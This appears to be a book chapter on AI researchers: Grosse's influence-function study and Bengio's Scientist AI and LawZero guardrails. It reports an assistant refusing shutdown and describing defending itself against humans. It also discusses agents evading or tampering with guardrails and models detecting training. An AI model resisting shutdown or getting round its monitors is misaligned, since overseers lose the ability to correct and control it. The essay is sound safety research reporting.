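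Curvature is hard to compute and store because it involves every pair of weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has a million rows and columns, or a trillion entries. Storing it would take about four terabytes at ordinary precision, and the method needs its inverse, which takes far more work to compute. Earlier researchers had either kept only the diagonal, which ignores how the weights interact, or approximated the answer with hundreds of small calculations per step.

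*Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC, which approximates the loss curvature using the structure of each layer's gradient. For a single example, the gradient for the weight between input *j* and output *i* is *a*ⱼ*g*ᵢ, where *a*ⱼ is the value of the input and *g*ᵢ is how much the loss would change if the output rose slightly. The curvature entry for that weight and the weight between input *l* and output *k* is the average of *a*ⱼ*g*ᵢ*a*ₗ*g*ₖ over many examples. K-FAC replaces this with the average of *a*ⱼ*a*ₗ multiplied by the average of *g*ᵢ*g*ₖ.

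The first of these averages involves only inputs, and the second only outputs. The trillion-entry matrix then comes from two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, which have two million entries in total. This way of combining two matrices is called a Kronecker product, written *A* ⊗ *S*. Because (*A* ⊗ *S*)⁻¹ = *A*⁻¹ ⊗ *S*⁻¹, a computer can invert the two small matrices without ever building the large one. The work of inverting a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its width, so for this layer the method reduces the work by a factor of about 500 million.

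An average of products equals the product of the averages only when the two parts are unrelated, and in a real network they are related. Martens and Grosse called substituting one for the other a major approximation that would probably never become exact under realistic assumptions. They defended it by showing that it captured the coarse structure of the true matrix well in a small network. A step of K-FAC took only several times as much computation as an ordinary one and made much more progress. On some standard tests, K-FAC trained networks much faster than carefully tuned gradient descent. The 2025 tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* still ranks it among the most prominent approximations of its kind.

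K-FAC was capabilities research in the plainest sense, and nothing in the 2015 paper's argument concerns safety.

### Influence functions

Training data attribution is the attempt to work out which training examples led a model to behave as it does. The obvious method is to delete an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this for millions of examples would take too much computation with a large model. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and Koh and Liang brought into deep learning in 2017, estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

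Let *θ* be the model's weights, *z* a training example, *L* the loss and *f* the behaviour to explain, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The influence of *z* on *f* is

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*)

The last term is the gradient of the loss on *z*, and the minus sign gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights. *H* is the curvature matrix of the training loss, and its inverse determines how far the weights would move under that push before the other examples counteract it. The first term converts this movement into a change in the behaviour. Adding one copy of *z* to *N* training examples changes *f* by about *I*(*z*)/*N*.

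A model with one weight shows that the formula works. Suppose the model estimates the average of 99 numbers, its loss is half the squared error, and the average is 10. Somebody then adds the number 110. The gradient of the loss on the new number is 10 − 110 = −100. The curvature is 1 and the behaviour is the estimate itself, so the influence is 100. Dividing by 99 gives a predicted rise of 1.01. The actual rise is 1, from 10 to 11.

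With billions of weights, *H*⁻¹ is hard to compute. It is the same inverse that Martens and Grosse had needed for training. Earlier work on influence usually used LiSSA, which approximates the answer through repeated calculations, often thousands, and has to start again for each new behaviour. K-FAC inverts its small matrices once, and each new behaviour then requires only some matrix multiplication.

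### Applying the method to language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model previously studied this way had 300 million. The paper came from Anthropic. Bowman was a co-author, and Duvenaud gave comments.

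The team used EK-FAC, other researchers' refinement of K-FAC, which keeps the same directions but remeasures the curvature along each one. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, EK-FAC requires storing about three million numbers instead of a trillion. In tests on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and at least ten times faster.

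The remaining problem was that calculating a gradient for every training text would take as much computation as training the model, and the team would have had to repeat it for each behaviour. One solution was to examine only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the answer, but this would miss texts related to it only in meaning. The other was to compress the calculations for many behaviours to fit them all in memory, then compare each training text with all of them at once. With this method, the team searched at least ten million passages for most of its experiments, still only a fraction of the training data.

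In the best-known example, a user tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks it to agree to be shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it enjoys living and learning. For the smallest model, the most influential passages only shared short strings of words with this exchange. One was about Anglican bishops after the American Revolution, and another about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". For the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. The second described a man close to death in a desert.

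Results for other queries also suggest that larger models learn more from what a text is about and less from its exact words. For an arithmetic problem about a girl selling clips to her friends, the smallest model's most influential passages included one about a lawsuit over the clips on a lift cable, while the largest model's included worked arithmetic. The team also translated two queries into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English passages that had influenced the English versions had almost no effect on the translations, but their effect grew with each increase in model size.

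No single training passage had much influence on an answer. For the eight queries the team plotted on the 52-billion-parameter model, no passage would have raised the answer's log-probability by as much as 1, which would multiply its probability by about 2.7. Except for famous quotations, the team found no clear case of the assistant copying a training text.

These results bear on alignment because people disagree about what it means when a model produces text about seeking power or staying alive. In one query, the assistant's reply described a goal of becoming superintelligent and defending itself against humans. For the largest model, the most influential passage was an article about AI risk that used Russell's illustration of instrumental convergence, in which a robot disables its own off switch so that it can fetch coffee. This warning had apparently helped teach the model to produce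 the kind of reply it warned about. Grosse and colleagues took such findings as support for the view that the model was imitating rather than planning. But they called the evidence against planning weak, because if a model had learned to plan from a great many texts, each would have had too little influence to stand out.

The most surprising result was that a training sentence's influence depended on its word order. The team wrote a sentence about an invented country, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff." A training sentence influenced the model's ability to complete this if it mentioned the presidency before the name. If the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the presidency made no further difference. The remaining influence came from the name alone, so the model had learned nothing from that sentence about who was president. Translation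 showed a similar pattern. A passage of English sentences followed by their Chinese translations had an influence of 0.116 on a translation into Chinese. With the order reversed, the influence was 0.030, only slightly more than the 0.020 for the Chinese text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggested that a network processes words it has already read mainly in its lower layers and chooses the next word in its upper layers. If so, a fact learned in one set of layers would not be available in the other. They stressed that this was a finding about influence functions, and that full training might transfer facts between the layers in ways the influence estimates can't detect.

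Their analysis also left out fine-tuning, the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and covered only some of each model's weights. The assistant that had refused to be shut down was larger than any of the four models. The Hal passage may therefore help explain why a model could produce such a refusal, but not why the finished assistant did.

### Do the estimates predict retraining?

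Influence functions often fail to predict what retraining a large network would do. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared the functions' estimates with actual retraining. For a tiny network trained with weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, the estimated and actual rankings of training examples had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 means perfect agreement. Without weight decay, the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered it from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also made the estimates worse, and language models are far wider and deeper than these networks.

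Grosse and his students and colleagues had already answered this criticism in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022), which traced the mismatch to five causes. Two are real errors that turned out to be minor. The formula assumes that effects are proportional to small changes, and computers only approximate the inverse.

The other three causes are differences between what the formula estimates and what retraining measures. A large network has many equally good solutions, so retraining from scratch may reach a different one for reasons unrelated to the deleted example. Engineers usually stop training before the loss stops falling, so further training changes the weights even if no example is deleted. Researchers also add a small constant to the curvature matrix so that it has an inverse. This keeps the estimated weights close to the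 original ones.

Bae and colleagues proposed comparing the estimates with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead. To compute it, researchers adjust the trained network to do worse on the example they want to remove, while penalising changes to its predictions on the training data and large changes to its weights. The table gives the correlations between influence estimates and three measures of the effect of removing an example, for five networks trained to recognise handwritten digits.

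| Network | Retraining from the beginning | Retraining from the trained network | PBRF | PBRF, ranks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The close match with the PBRF is convincing for three of the networks, but the last column shows a weaker result for LeNet, with a correlation of 0.52. Someone looking for the most influential texts needs the right ranking, and a correlation that low would put many texts in the wrong place.

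The larger question is whether the PBRF is worth estimating. Bae and colleagues argued that it serves for most of the original purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, and that retraining is a poor standard because it mixes in the effects of longer training. Basu and colleagues had themselves found retraining noisy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But a developer may want to know whether a model would still resist being shut down if nobody had trained it on science fiction, and that is a question about retraining. Grosse and colleagues admitted in 2023 that they had tested their estimates only against the PBRF and had not examined how well it reflects the parts of training they wanted to understand.

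Li, Zhao and colleagues renewed the criticism in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), which found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests on LLMs. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had finished, and, most fundamentally, that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour. The last objection applies less directly to Grosse's work, which measures the effect on the probability of one exact answer. But that probability is still a narrow measure of behaviour, because a model can refuse to be shut down in thousands of different wordings.

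### Data attribution since 2025

Researchers have largely accepted the 2022 answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, says the original influence functions perform poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a classical remedy. *Steering by Influence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal values while it runs.

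Some of the newer work also tests attributions by changing the training data, which addresses the main weakness of the 2023 study. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, checked its attributions by retraining, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single processor. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces specific components inside a language model to the texts that helped form them, then confirms the link by altering those texts. Grosse and his colleagues had expected their own estimates to miss how such components form.

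Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use a different method in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. They take a text a model has produced, train the model slightly to make that text more or less likely, and check which training texts it then predicts better or worse. They report better results than earlier methods. *dattri-LLM* (2026) is a software library that collects attribution methods for LLMs.

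Data attribution methods can disagree with one another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) raises the possibility that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. For example, a company in a copyright dispute might pick a method that finds the claimant's books had little influence.

Grosse has continued to work on data attribution. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) cites a 2024 paper of his on attribution through "approximate unrolling" and a later one on valuing training data at the scale of LLMs. Valuing data could help a safety researcher find the source of a model's unwanted behavior, but it could also help a developer choose data that would make the next model more capable.

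### One calculation, two purposes

In training, K-FAC computes each step for the weights by multiplying the gradient for a batch of examples by the inverse of the approximate curvature matrix. In attribution, Grosse and colleagues multiply the gradient for a single text by the same kind of inverse to estimate how the weights would have moved if that text had counted for slightly more. The technique carried over almost unchanged, and it became more practical because they can compute the inverse just once for a finished model, whereas training requires updating it as the weights change.

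In 2015 Grosse wanted to reduce the loss in fewer steps, and he now wants to explain behaviour that the loss doesn't measure, such as a refusal to be shut down. This makes the curvature approximation riskier to rely on, because errors are harder to notice. During training, a poor estimate soon becomes obvious because the loss stops falling. But a researcher who uses one to trace a behaviour to a science-fiction story gets a plausible list of passages whether or not it is right, and checking it may take months of retraining.

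## Yoshua Bengio: from deep learning to AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio began his research career in 1986 and turned to AI alignment in 2023, at the age of 59. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. He stayed at the Université de Montréal rather than joining a frontier laboratory as Bowman, Duvenaud and Grosse did. He stopped taking new students, and in 2025 he launched a non-profit to build AI with no goals of its own.

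Bengio described his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an August 2023 essay. He began by correcting a BBC headline from 31 May, which reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He denied ever saying this to the BBC or anyone else. He had instead said that the situation was emotionally hard for people who had built a career and identity around doing something useful for society. He meant that he was reconsidering whether his research, which aimed to close the gap between the best AI and human intelligence, still fitted his values.

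Bengio was mostly trying to decide what to do next, though the BBC's word suggested that he regretted his past. The headline was roughly right about how strongly he felt. Later that August he told TIME that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone".

### Ten years of hearing the argument

Bengio wrote that for most of his career he hardly thought about harmful uses of AI because his results seemed so far from human abilities. As companies took up deep learning in the 2010s, he became interested in its social effects and helped start the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI. He also read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of superhuman machines. He understood the argument but had not "fully digested what it meant emotionally"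 for himself and his career.

Bengio kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He thought it would probably look quite different from current systems, so nobody could yet design safety measures for it. He also expected AI to do a lot of good in the meantime, and he was glad that some people studied safety.

David Krueger remembers more resistance than that. He had gone into AI largely because he feared it could lead to human extinction, and when he came to Montreal for a master's degree in 2013 and told his fellow students so, they looked at him as if he were crazy. After Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the subject into the newspapers in 2014, Krueger recalls, Bengio blamed the worries on people reading too much science fiction and went on Radio-Canada to play them down. Bengio also sent his research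 group an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's first open letter. Krueger objected, and the email thread ran to 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. In person, Bengio argued that whales aren't superintelligent even though they have bigger brains than people.

Bengio gave a milder version in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from autumn 2023. He said that he had supervised Krueger, who was very concerned about these questions, and "didn't really pay too much attention", though the eleven emails suggest he paid more than that implies. Krueger is also writing from memory, about an argument in which Bengio later came to agree with him. Still, his account suggests that Bengio had not simply overlooked the risk. He had heard the case for it from his own student several years before Russell's book, and had argued against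 it in public. Having the arguments explained to him was not enough to persuade him, though it may be enough for some researchers.

### The winter of ChatGPT

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found unusual cases where its answers were incoherent, which fitted his view that neural networks lacked "system 2" abilities, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for slow, deliberate reasoning as opposed to fast intuition. Within a month or two, however, Bengio was increasingly impressed. The model had largely mastered language and could usually produce at least the appearance of reasoning. GPT-4 reasoned better, and he thought its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computation, the training time and the data.

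His own research gave him another reason to worry. He had spent over two years on a new way of training large networks that might supply the reasoning existing models lacked. Given this work and how good the models already were, he concluded that his old estimate of "decades to centuries" could not be right. He replaced it with 5 to 20 years, at 90% confidence.

This is a better reason than surprise at a chatbot, but it is hard for others to check because it rested partly on his hopes for unfinished work. He also gave slightly different numbers in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, where his earlier range is 20 to 100 years and he gives the new range, for superhuman AI, with 95% confidence. The ranges look like rough judgements, though every version shifts in the same direction by a similar amount.

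Russell's book had started to convince Bengio that making advanced AI safe was hard, and now he thought such AI might arrive in five years. He told Obsolete that the rest was like "one plus one equals two". So it was mainly his timeline that changed in 2023. He read more about safety that winter and spring, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter.

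His research changed more slowly. On the *Research* page of his website, Bengio dates his pivot into safety research to the beginning of 2023. But when TIME interviewed him in late August, he still intended to start shifting his work towards technical safety. He seems to have changed his mind in the winter, changed his public position in March, and changed his research some time after that. He seems to have later remembered these changes as a single step.

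He did not claim that a catastrophe was likely. In the FAQ, he asked readers to estimate four probabilities, assuming that society and its regulations stay broadly as they are:

- *A*: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- *B*: if so, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: if so, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
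- *D*: if *B* or *C* happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then roughly *A* × [1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*). A fairly hopeful reader might choose 50%, 20%, 30% and 80% for *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. The middle term is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44, and the risk is 0.5 × 0.44 × 0.2, or 4.4%. The formula treats *B* and *C* as independent, and nobody can measure any of the inputs. But it shows why Bengio can argue for precautions without confidently predicting disaster. To reject his argument, a reader has to be very sure of at least one reassuring step.

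### Why researchers resist the conclusion

Bengio was puzzled that colleagues with similar values and access to the same facts disagreed so strongly about the risk. In the August essay, he attributed this partly to psychology. Most people want to believe that their work does some good. A researcher who accepts that AI could be catastrophic has to question the value of their career, and will be tempted to put the thought aside or look for comforting arguments. Bengio included himself among these researchers. He had a 20-month-old grandchild, and on some days he wished he could stop thinking about what might happen to the child.

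The other part concerns method. AI researchers are used to running many experiments before they claim anything, and there are no statistics on living with machines smarter than people. Bengio recalled a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi gave it a 10% chance and thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take precautions. This difference between being careful about claims and being careful about actions explains much of the disagreement in AI, even if no one is deceiving themselves.

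The psychological explanation can't show who is right, since worried researchers have motives too. A famous scientist who warns against his own field gets press coverage, and love for a grandchild can make an uncertain danger feel closer. Bengio acknowledged that his thinking was probably still biased, and asked people on both sides not to be overconfident. Self-interest may not fully explain his delay, because working on something else was sensible if he believed human-level AI was a century away.

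### Hinton and LeCun

Hinton left Google to warn about AI a few weeks after Bengio first spoke out. Bengio told TIME that they had reached nearly the same conclusion without talking to each other, and both expected AI to outperform people at all tasks within 5 to 20 years. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they had similar backgrounds and were reacting to the same models. By August, Bengio was also using Hinton's argument that a machine that learned only as well as a person could soon know far more than any person, because computers can copy what they have learned to one another exactly and in bulk. Human speech, by comparison, carries about 39 bits per second. Both men changed their public positions, but only Bengio took up a new research programme.

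LeCun shared their prize and had seen the same models, but did not join them. In the 2019 exchange with Russell, he argued that competent designers would build in safeguards, and he has remained one of the best-known sceptics. Bengio answered a similar objection in the FAQ by pointing out that companies keep finding loopholes in the law. Expertise in neural networks isn't enough to judge how well people can close such loopholes in advance, so neither man has special authority on the question because of his Turing Award.

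### Two theories and one dangerous action

In his August essay, Bengio compared overconfident people to statistical models that fit the same data but contradict each other wherever the data are thin. He advised being Bayesian, which means keeping every view that fits the facts and weighting each by its plausibility. He later applied the same idea to AI safety. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out how a guardrail, a filter on an AI agent's actions, should choose what to block when the true theory of the world is unknown.

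A Bayesian gives each theory a prior probability, multiplies it by how well the theory predicted the data, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These new values are the posterior probabilities. Suppose a guardrail has two theories left, with posterior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The first gives a proposed action a 0.001 chance of causing harm, and the second gives it 0.5. The average is

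0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509.

The average risk is 5%, so a guardrail that blocks actions above 10% would allow this one, even though the risk is tiny under one theory and one in two under the other.

The cautious rule multiplies each theory's probability by the harm it predicts, which gives 0.0009 for the first theory and 0.05 for the second. It picks the theory with the larger product and uses that theory's own estimate of harm. Here that is the second theory's estimate of 0.5, so the guardrail blocks the action. Bengio and his colleagues compare this to consulting a committee of wise people when one of them is right but it isn't known which. A vote might overrule that member, so it is safer to listen to the most worried one, after allowing for how plausible their theory is.

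They prove that with enough data this rule never underestimates the true risk, as long as the true theory is among the candidates and the observations are independent draws from one fixed source. As data accumulate, the true theory becomes more probable than any other, so a less probable theory can have a larger product only if it predicts at least as much harm. The proof doesn't establish how much data is enough.

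New evidence can also make the guardrail less strict. If each new observation is twice as likely under the first theory as under the second, six observations raise the odds in favour of the first theory from 9:1 to 576:1. The first theory then has the larger product, and the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.001.

An agent changes the world it observes, so its observations are not independent draws, and a different rule applies. The guardrail lists the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. It then uses the highest harm estimate among the theories it keeps. In the example, if *α* is 0.05, the second theory stays and the estimate is 0.5. If *α* is 0.2, the second theory drops out and the estimate is 0.001. If *α* is less than *δ* times the true theory's prior probability,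 then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the rule never underestimates the risk.

The team's own experiment suggests that this condition is demanding. A simulated agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and the game blew up if a reward was too high. The guardrail started with 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee requires *α* below 0.05/1,024, about 0.00005. With *α* near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent survived but earned little. With *α* near 1, the guardrail allowed too much and the game often blew up. With middling values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the simple average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the cautious rule at settings where the agent can still be useful.

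The first unsolved problem Bengio and colleagues list is overcaution. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.999 and puts the risk of harm at 0.0005, while a far-fetched one has a probability of 0.001 and predicts certain harm. The far-fetched theory has the larger product of probability and risk, so the first rule treats the action as certain to cause harm, although the average risk is about 0.15%. They also worry that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the guardrail's estimates.

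An agent might also tamper with the record of past harm. One theory could be that the record shows the actual harm, and another that it shows whatever someone wrote there. Both theories fit the data equally well until the record is first wrong. A guardrail with a low *α* keeps both, so it can treat that first act of tampering as a harm to prevent.

### Sampling explanations

A real-world guardrail would have too many theories to list. Even the toy game had 1,024, and the number would double with each extra yes-or-no feature. Bengio's answer, which statisticians call amortised inference, comes from his earlier research on probabilistic inference. His team proposes to train a neural network in advance to suggest plausible theories quickly, so that the guardrail doesn't need to search from scratch for every decision.

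One tool for this is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which Bengio had helped develop from 2021. It builds an object step by step, for example by adding atoms to a molecule or causes to an explanation. It is trained to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its score. If three explanations score 6, 3 and 1, a well-trained GFlowNet produces them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A system that had learned to maximise the score would always produce the first one.

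This difference matters a great deal for a cautious guardrail. If an explanation's score is its prior probability multiplied by how well it fits the data, the GFlowNet produces explanations in proportion to their posterior probabilities. It would therefore produce the unlikely but alarming theory in the earlier example about one time in ten, while a maximiser would never produce it.

Bengio's methods carried over to his new work about as directly as Grosse's did, and the overlap is just as awkward. In the FAQ, he described a plausible way to build superhuman AI: training current generative networks as inference machines that could reason and plan better. Two years later, an inference machine was half of his proposal for safe AI. He had given it a different purpose and added restrictions, but if it works, it could also help people who want more capable agents.

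### The Scientist AI

In 2003 Bengio showed that neural networks could learn patterns in language by predicting the next word, which laid the foundations for LLMs. He now considers this kind of training one source of risk, because a model that imitates people may also pick up human drives such as self-preservation. RLHF adds an incentive to please people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) therefore proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it.

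Bengio and his co-authors argue that an agent needs intelligence, goals and affordances (ways to act on the world) to be dangerous. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, can be very intelligent but has practically no affordances. The Scientist AI would be as intelligent as possible, with very few affordances and no goals.

It has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what caused the observations. An inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that a possible answer to a question is true. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. Given the data and the prior probabilities, each question has exactly one correct probability, so a perfect version could not choose an answer for its effect on people. A real network would only approximate that probability. Bengio and his colleagues expect the approximation to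 improve with more computing power, making the system safer as it grows, whereas they think agents become more dangerous.

The system must also separate what people say from what is true. Suppose writers on fifty websites say that a headache pill works. An ordinary language model learns that people write this about the pill. The Scientist AI would record that the writers made the claim and treat whether the pill works as a separate unknown. They may have made it because the pill works or because the manufacturer paid them, and results from a clinical trial would help to decide between these explanations. When asked about the pill, the system would give the probability that it works.

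Even an honest prediction can influence events, such as when a forecast changes how people vote. To reduce this effect, users could ask the system to predict what would happen if it didn't exist or nobody saw its answers.

Bengio and his colleagues want to use the Scientist AI to do research, act as a guardrail for agents, and help design more powerful systems safely. They plan to start with the guardrail, which they would make by further training an existing frontier model. Later they plan to train a new system from scratch, which will take longer. Their strongest safety argument applies to the new system, because only that system would avoid the imitation and reward training that they blame for unwanted goals.

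### The safety case of 2026

A network might still acquire goals that nobody gave it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that this would be very unlikely if training satisfied a condition called consequence invariance, which requires that training never favour a predictor because of what happens after people use its predictions.

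For example, if a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. Developers who kept the version with the best record after release could therefore select one that causes bank runs. Consequence invariance requires them to train and choose the system using a fixed set of data. They may add later events to the data for a new training run, but may not reward a predictor for causing those events. This would also rule out the normal commercial practice of keeping whichever version users like best.

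The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

The team groups all possible predictors by how closely they match the correct probabilities. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured *R* or *C* for a real network.

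The theorem is useful only if both numbers are small. Bengio and his colleagues think *R* is small because the harms they consider would require the predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way, which random errors would hardly ever do. They think *C* is small because training doesn't reward causing harm. A sceptic could answer that the coordinated errors wouldn't have to arise separately, because a single hidden goal in the network would produce them all. The team replies that training never rewards such a goal and that the errors would worsen the predictor's score. This reply is weaker if the errors appear only on questions that training rarely covers, and the most dangerous questions may be among them.

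The guardrail in this design also differs from the 2024 one. It compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it doesn't. In the earlier example, the average risk was 0.0509. If the risk of harm without an answer were 0.001, answering would raise the odds of harm about 54-fold, and a guardrail with a tenfold threshold would withhold the answer. This design depends on the average being accurate, but it doesn't need to look for the most worrying theory.

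LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release about the work, says that the chance of training a dangerous system is "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. A working system that meets those conditions is still a long way off. The design depends on separating claims from facts, for example, but the team lists only what a method for doing this must achieve and gives no complete algorithm. The safety case also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that other people build around the predictor.

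### LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero, the organisation behind this work, in June 2025. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, it grew out of Mila, the AI institute he founded in Montreal, and many of its researchers have connections there. Bengio is LawZero's scientific director and co-president, and David Duvenaud is one of its advisers.

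TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* put LawZero's initial funding at $30 million and its staff at over a dozen researchers. The backers included the Future of Life Institute, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. The Canadian article *How to keep AI in check?*, from Be Giant, gives $40 million. The two amounts would be about the same if the first is in US dollars and the second in Canadian dollars. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a gift of computing resources from Nvidia, whose chips are also used to train many of the agents that Bengio worries about.

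In September 2026, LawZero announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to the Polish TVN24 news report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

BetaKit reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit to protect itself from market and government pressure, but the Canadian and German governments have now promised it several times as much money as its first donors gave. The ministers who announced the funding spoke of jobs and technological sovereignty as well as safety. These aims could conflict if the safest design proved slow to produce anything either country could use.

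LawZero's published results are so far mostly theoretical. Its *Research* page includes the 2025 proposal, a shorter overview for general readers and an experiment on existing language models. In the experiment, researchers disturbed a model's internal numerical values while it read one sentence in a passage, then asked it which sentence it had been reading when they did so. All the models tested, which had between 8 and 32 billion parameters, could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing examples, the models could also learn to distinguish random noise from dropout, a training technique that sets some of the values to zero.

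A model that can tell when it is being trained could behave well only during training. The experiment doesn't show that any model does this, since the researchers asked about the disturbance directly and offered a choice of answers. It is relevant to the dangers Bengio describes, but it doesn't test his solution. LawZero has yet to publish a test of a complete Scientist AI, so nobody can yet say how accurate one would be compared with an ordinary language model.

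### Would agents win anyway?

Companies want AI that can do things for their customers. If the Scientist AI only answers questions, most companies may ignore it and build agents, which will then do most of the work and create most of the risk.

Bengio replies in part that people can do a lot without agents. In science, for example, a system that can calculate what each theory predicts can also identify the experiment that would best distinguish between the theories, and leave people to carry it out. This is convincing for research, where an experiment may take months anyway, but less convincing for customer service or programming, where customers are paying for the action itself.

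He also proposes using the Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks each risky action before a company's agent takes it. The company could keep its agent, so the two systems would not compete directly. But Bengio has said that the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it watches, or the agent may get around it. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the frontier laboratories, which have far more money. According to TRT World, he hoped to demonstrate the method on open-source models first and then persuade donors, governments or the laboratories to pay for a full-scale version. The Canadian and German funding is a first success for that plan, though it is still small next to what the leading companies spend.

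Even a good guardrail adds delay and expense, and sometimes blocks useful actions. A company under pressure from its rivals would be tempted to relax the threshold, much as Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause. Bengio told Obsolete in 2023 that safe AI might be slower and more expensive, and that governments would have to require it, as they require safe bridges and medicines. Bengio and colleagues add that countries may find it easier to agree on limits if they can get most of the benefits safely. That would help with medicine and science, but probably less with weapons, where a government may want an agent because it acts faster than people can.

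### Turning a predictor into an agent

Very little extra code could turn the Scientist AI into an agent. A program could ask it how likely each of a hundred actions is to achieve some goal, carry out the one most likely to succeed, report the result and ask again. Together, the program and the Scientist AI would be pursuing that goal, even though the Scientist AI would still have no goals of its own.

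Bengio knew how easily a system that only answers questions could be turned into an agent. In 2023 he had cited AutoGPT, which did much the same with GPT-4, as a reason to worry about chatbots. Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of conversion in their proposal and suggest having another copy of the Scientist AI check each question and answer and reject any that are too risky. They also call for tight security, laws and international treaties, because they don't think technical measures will be enough.

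The check would work only while the people who controlled the system wanted to use it. Anyone who stole the predictor, or built their own from the published design, could leave the check out. Bengio's proposal is therefore mainly a defence against developers creating a dangerous agent by accident. That would still be valuable, since developers are least likely to notice goals they didn't intend. But a very accurate predictor would also be very useful to anyone building an agent on purpose, so the safety of LawZero's research will depend more on who controls the result as the research progresses.

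## Alex Irpan: from robot learning to a safety team

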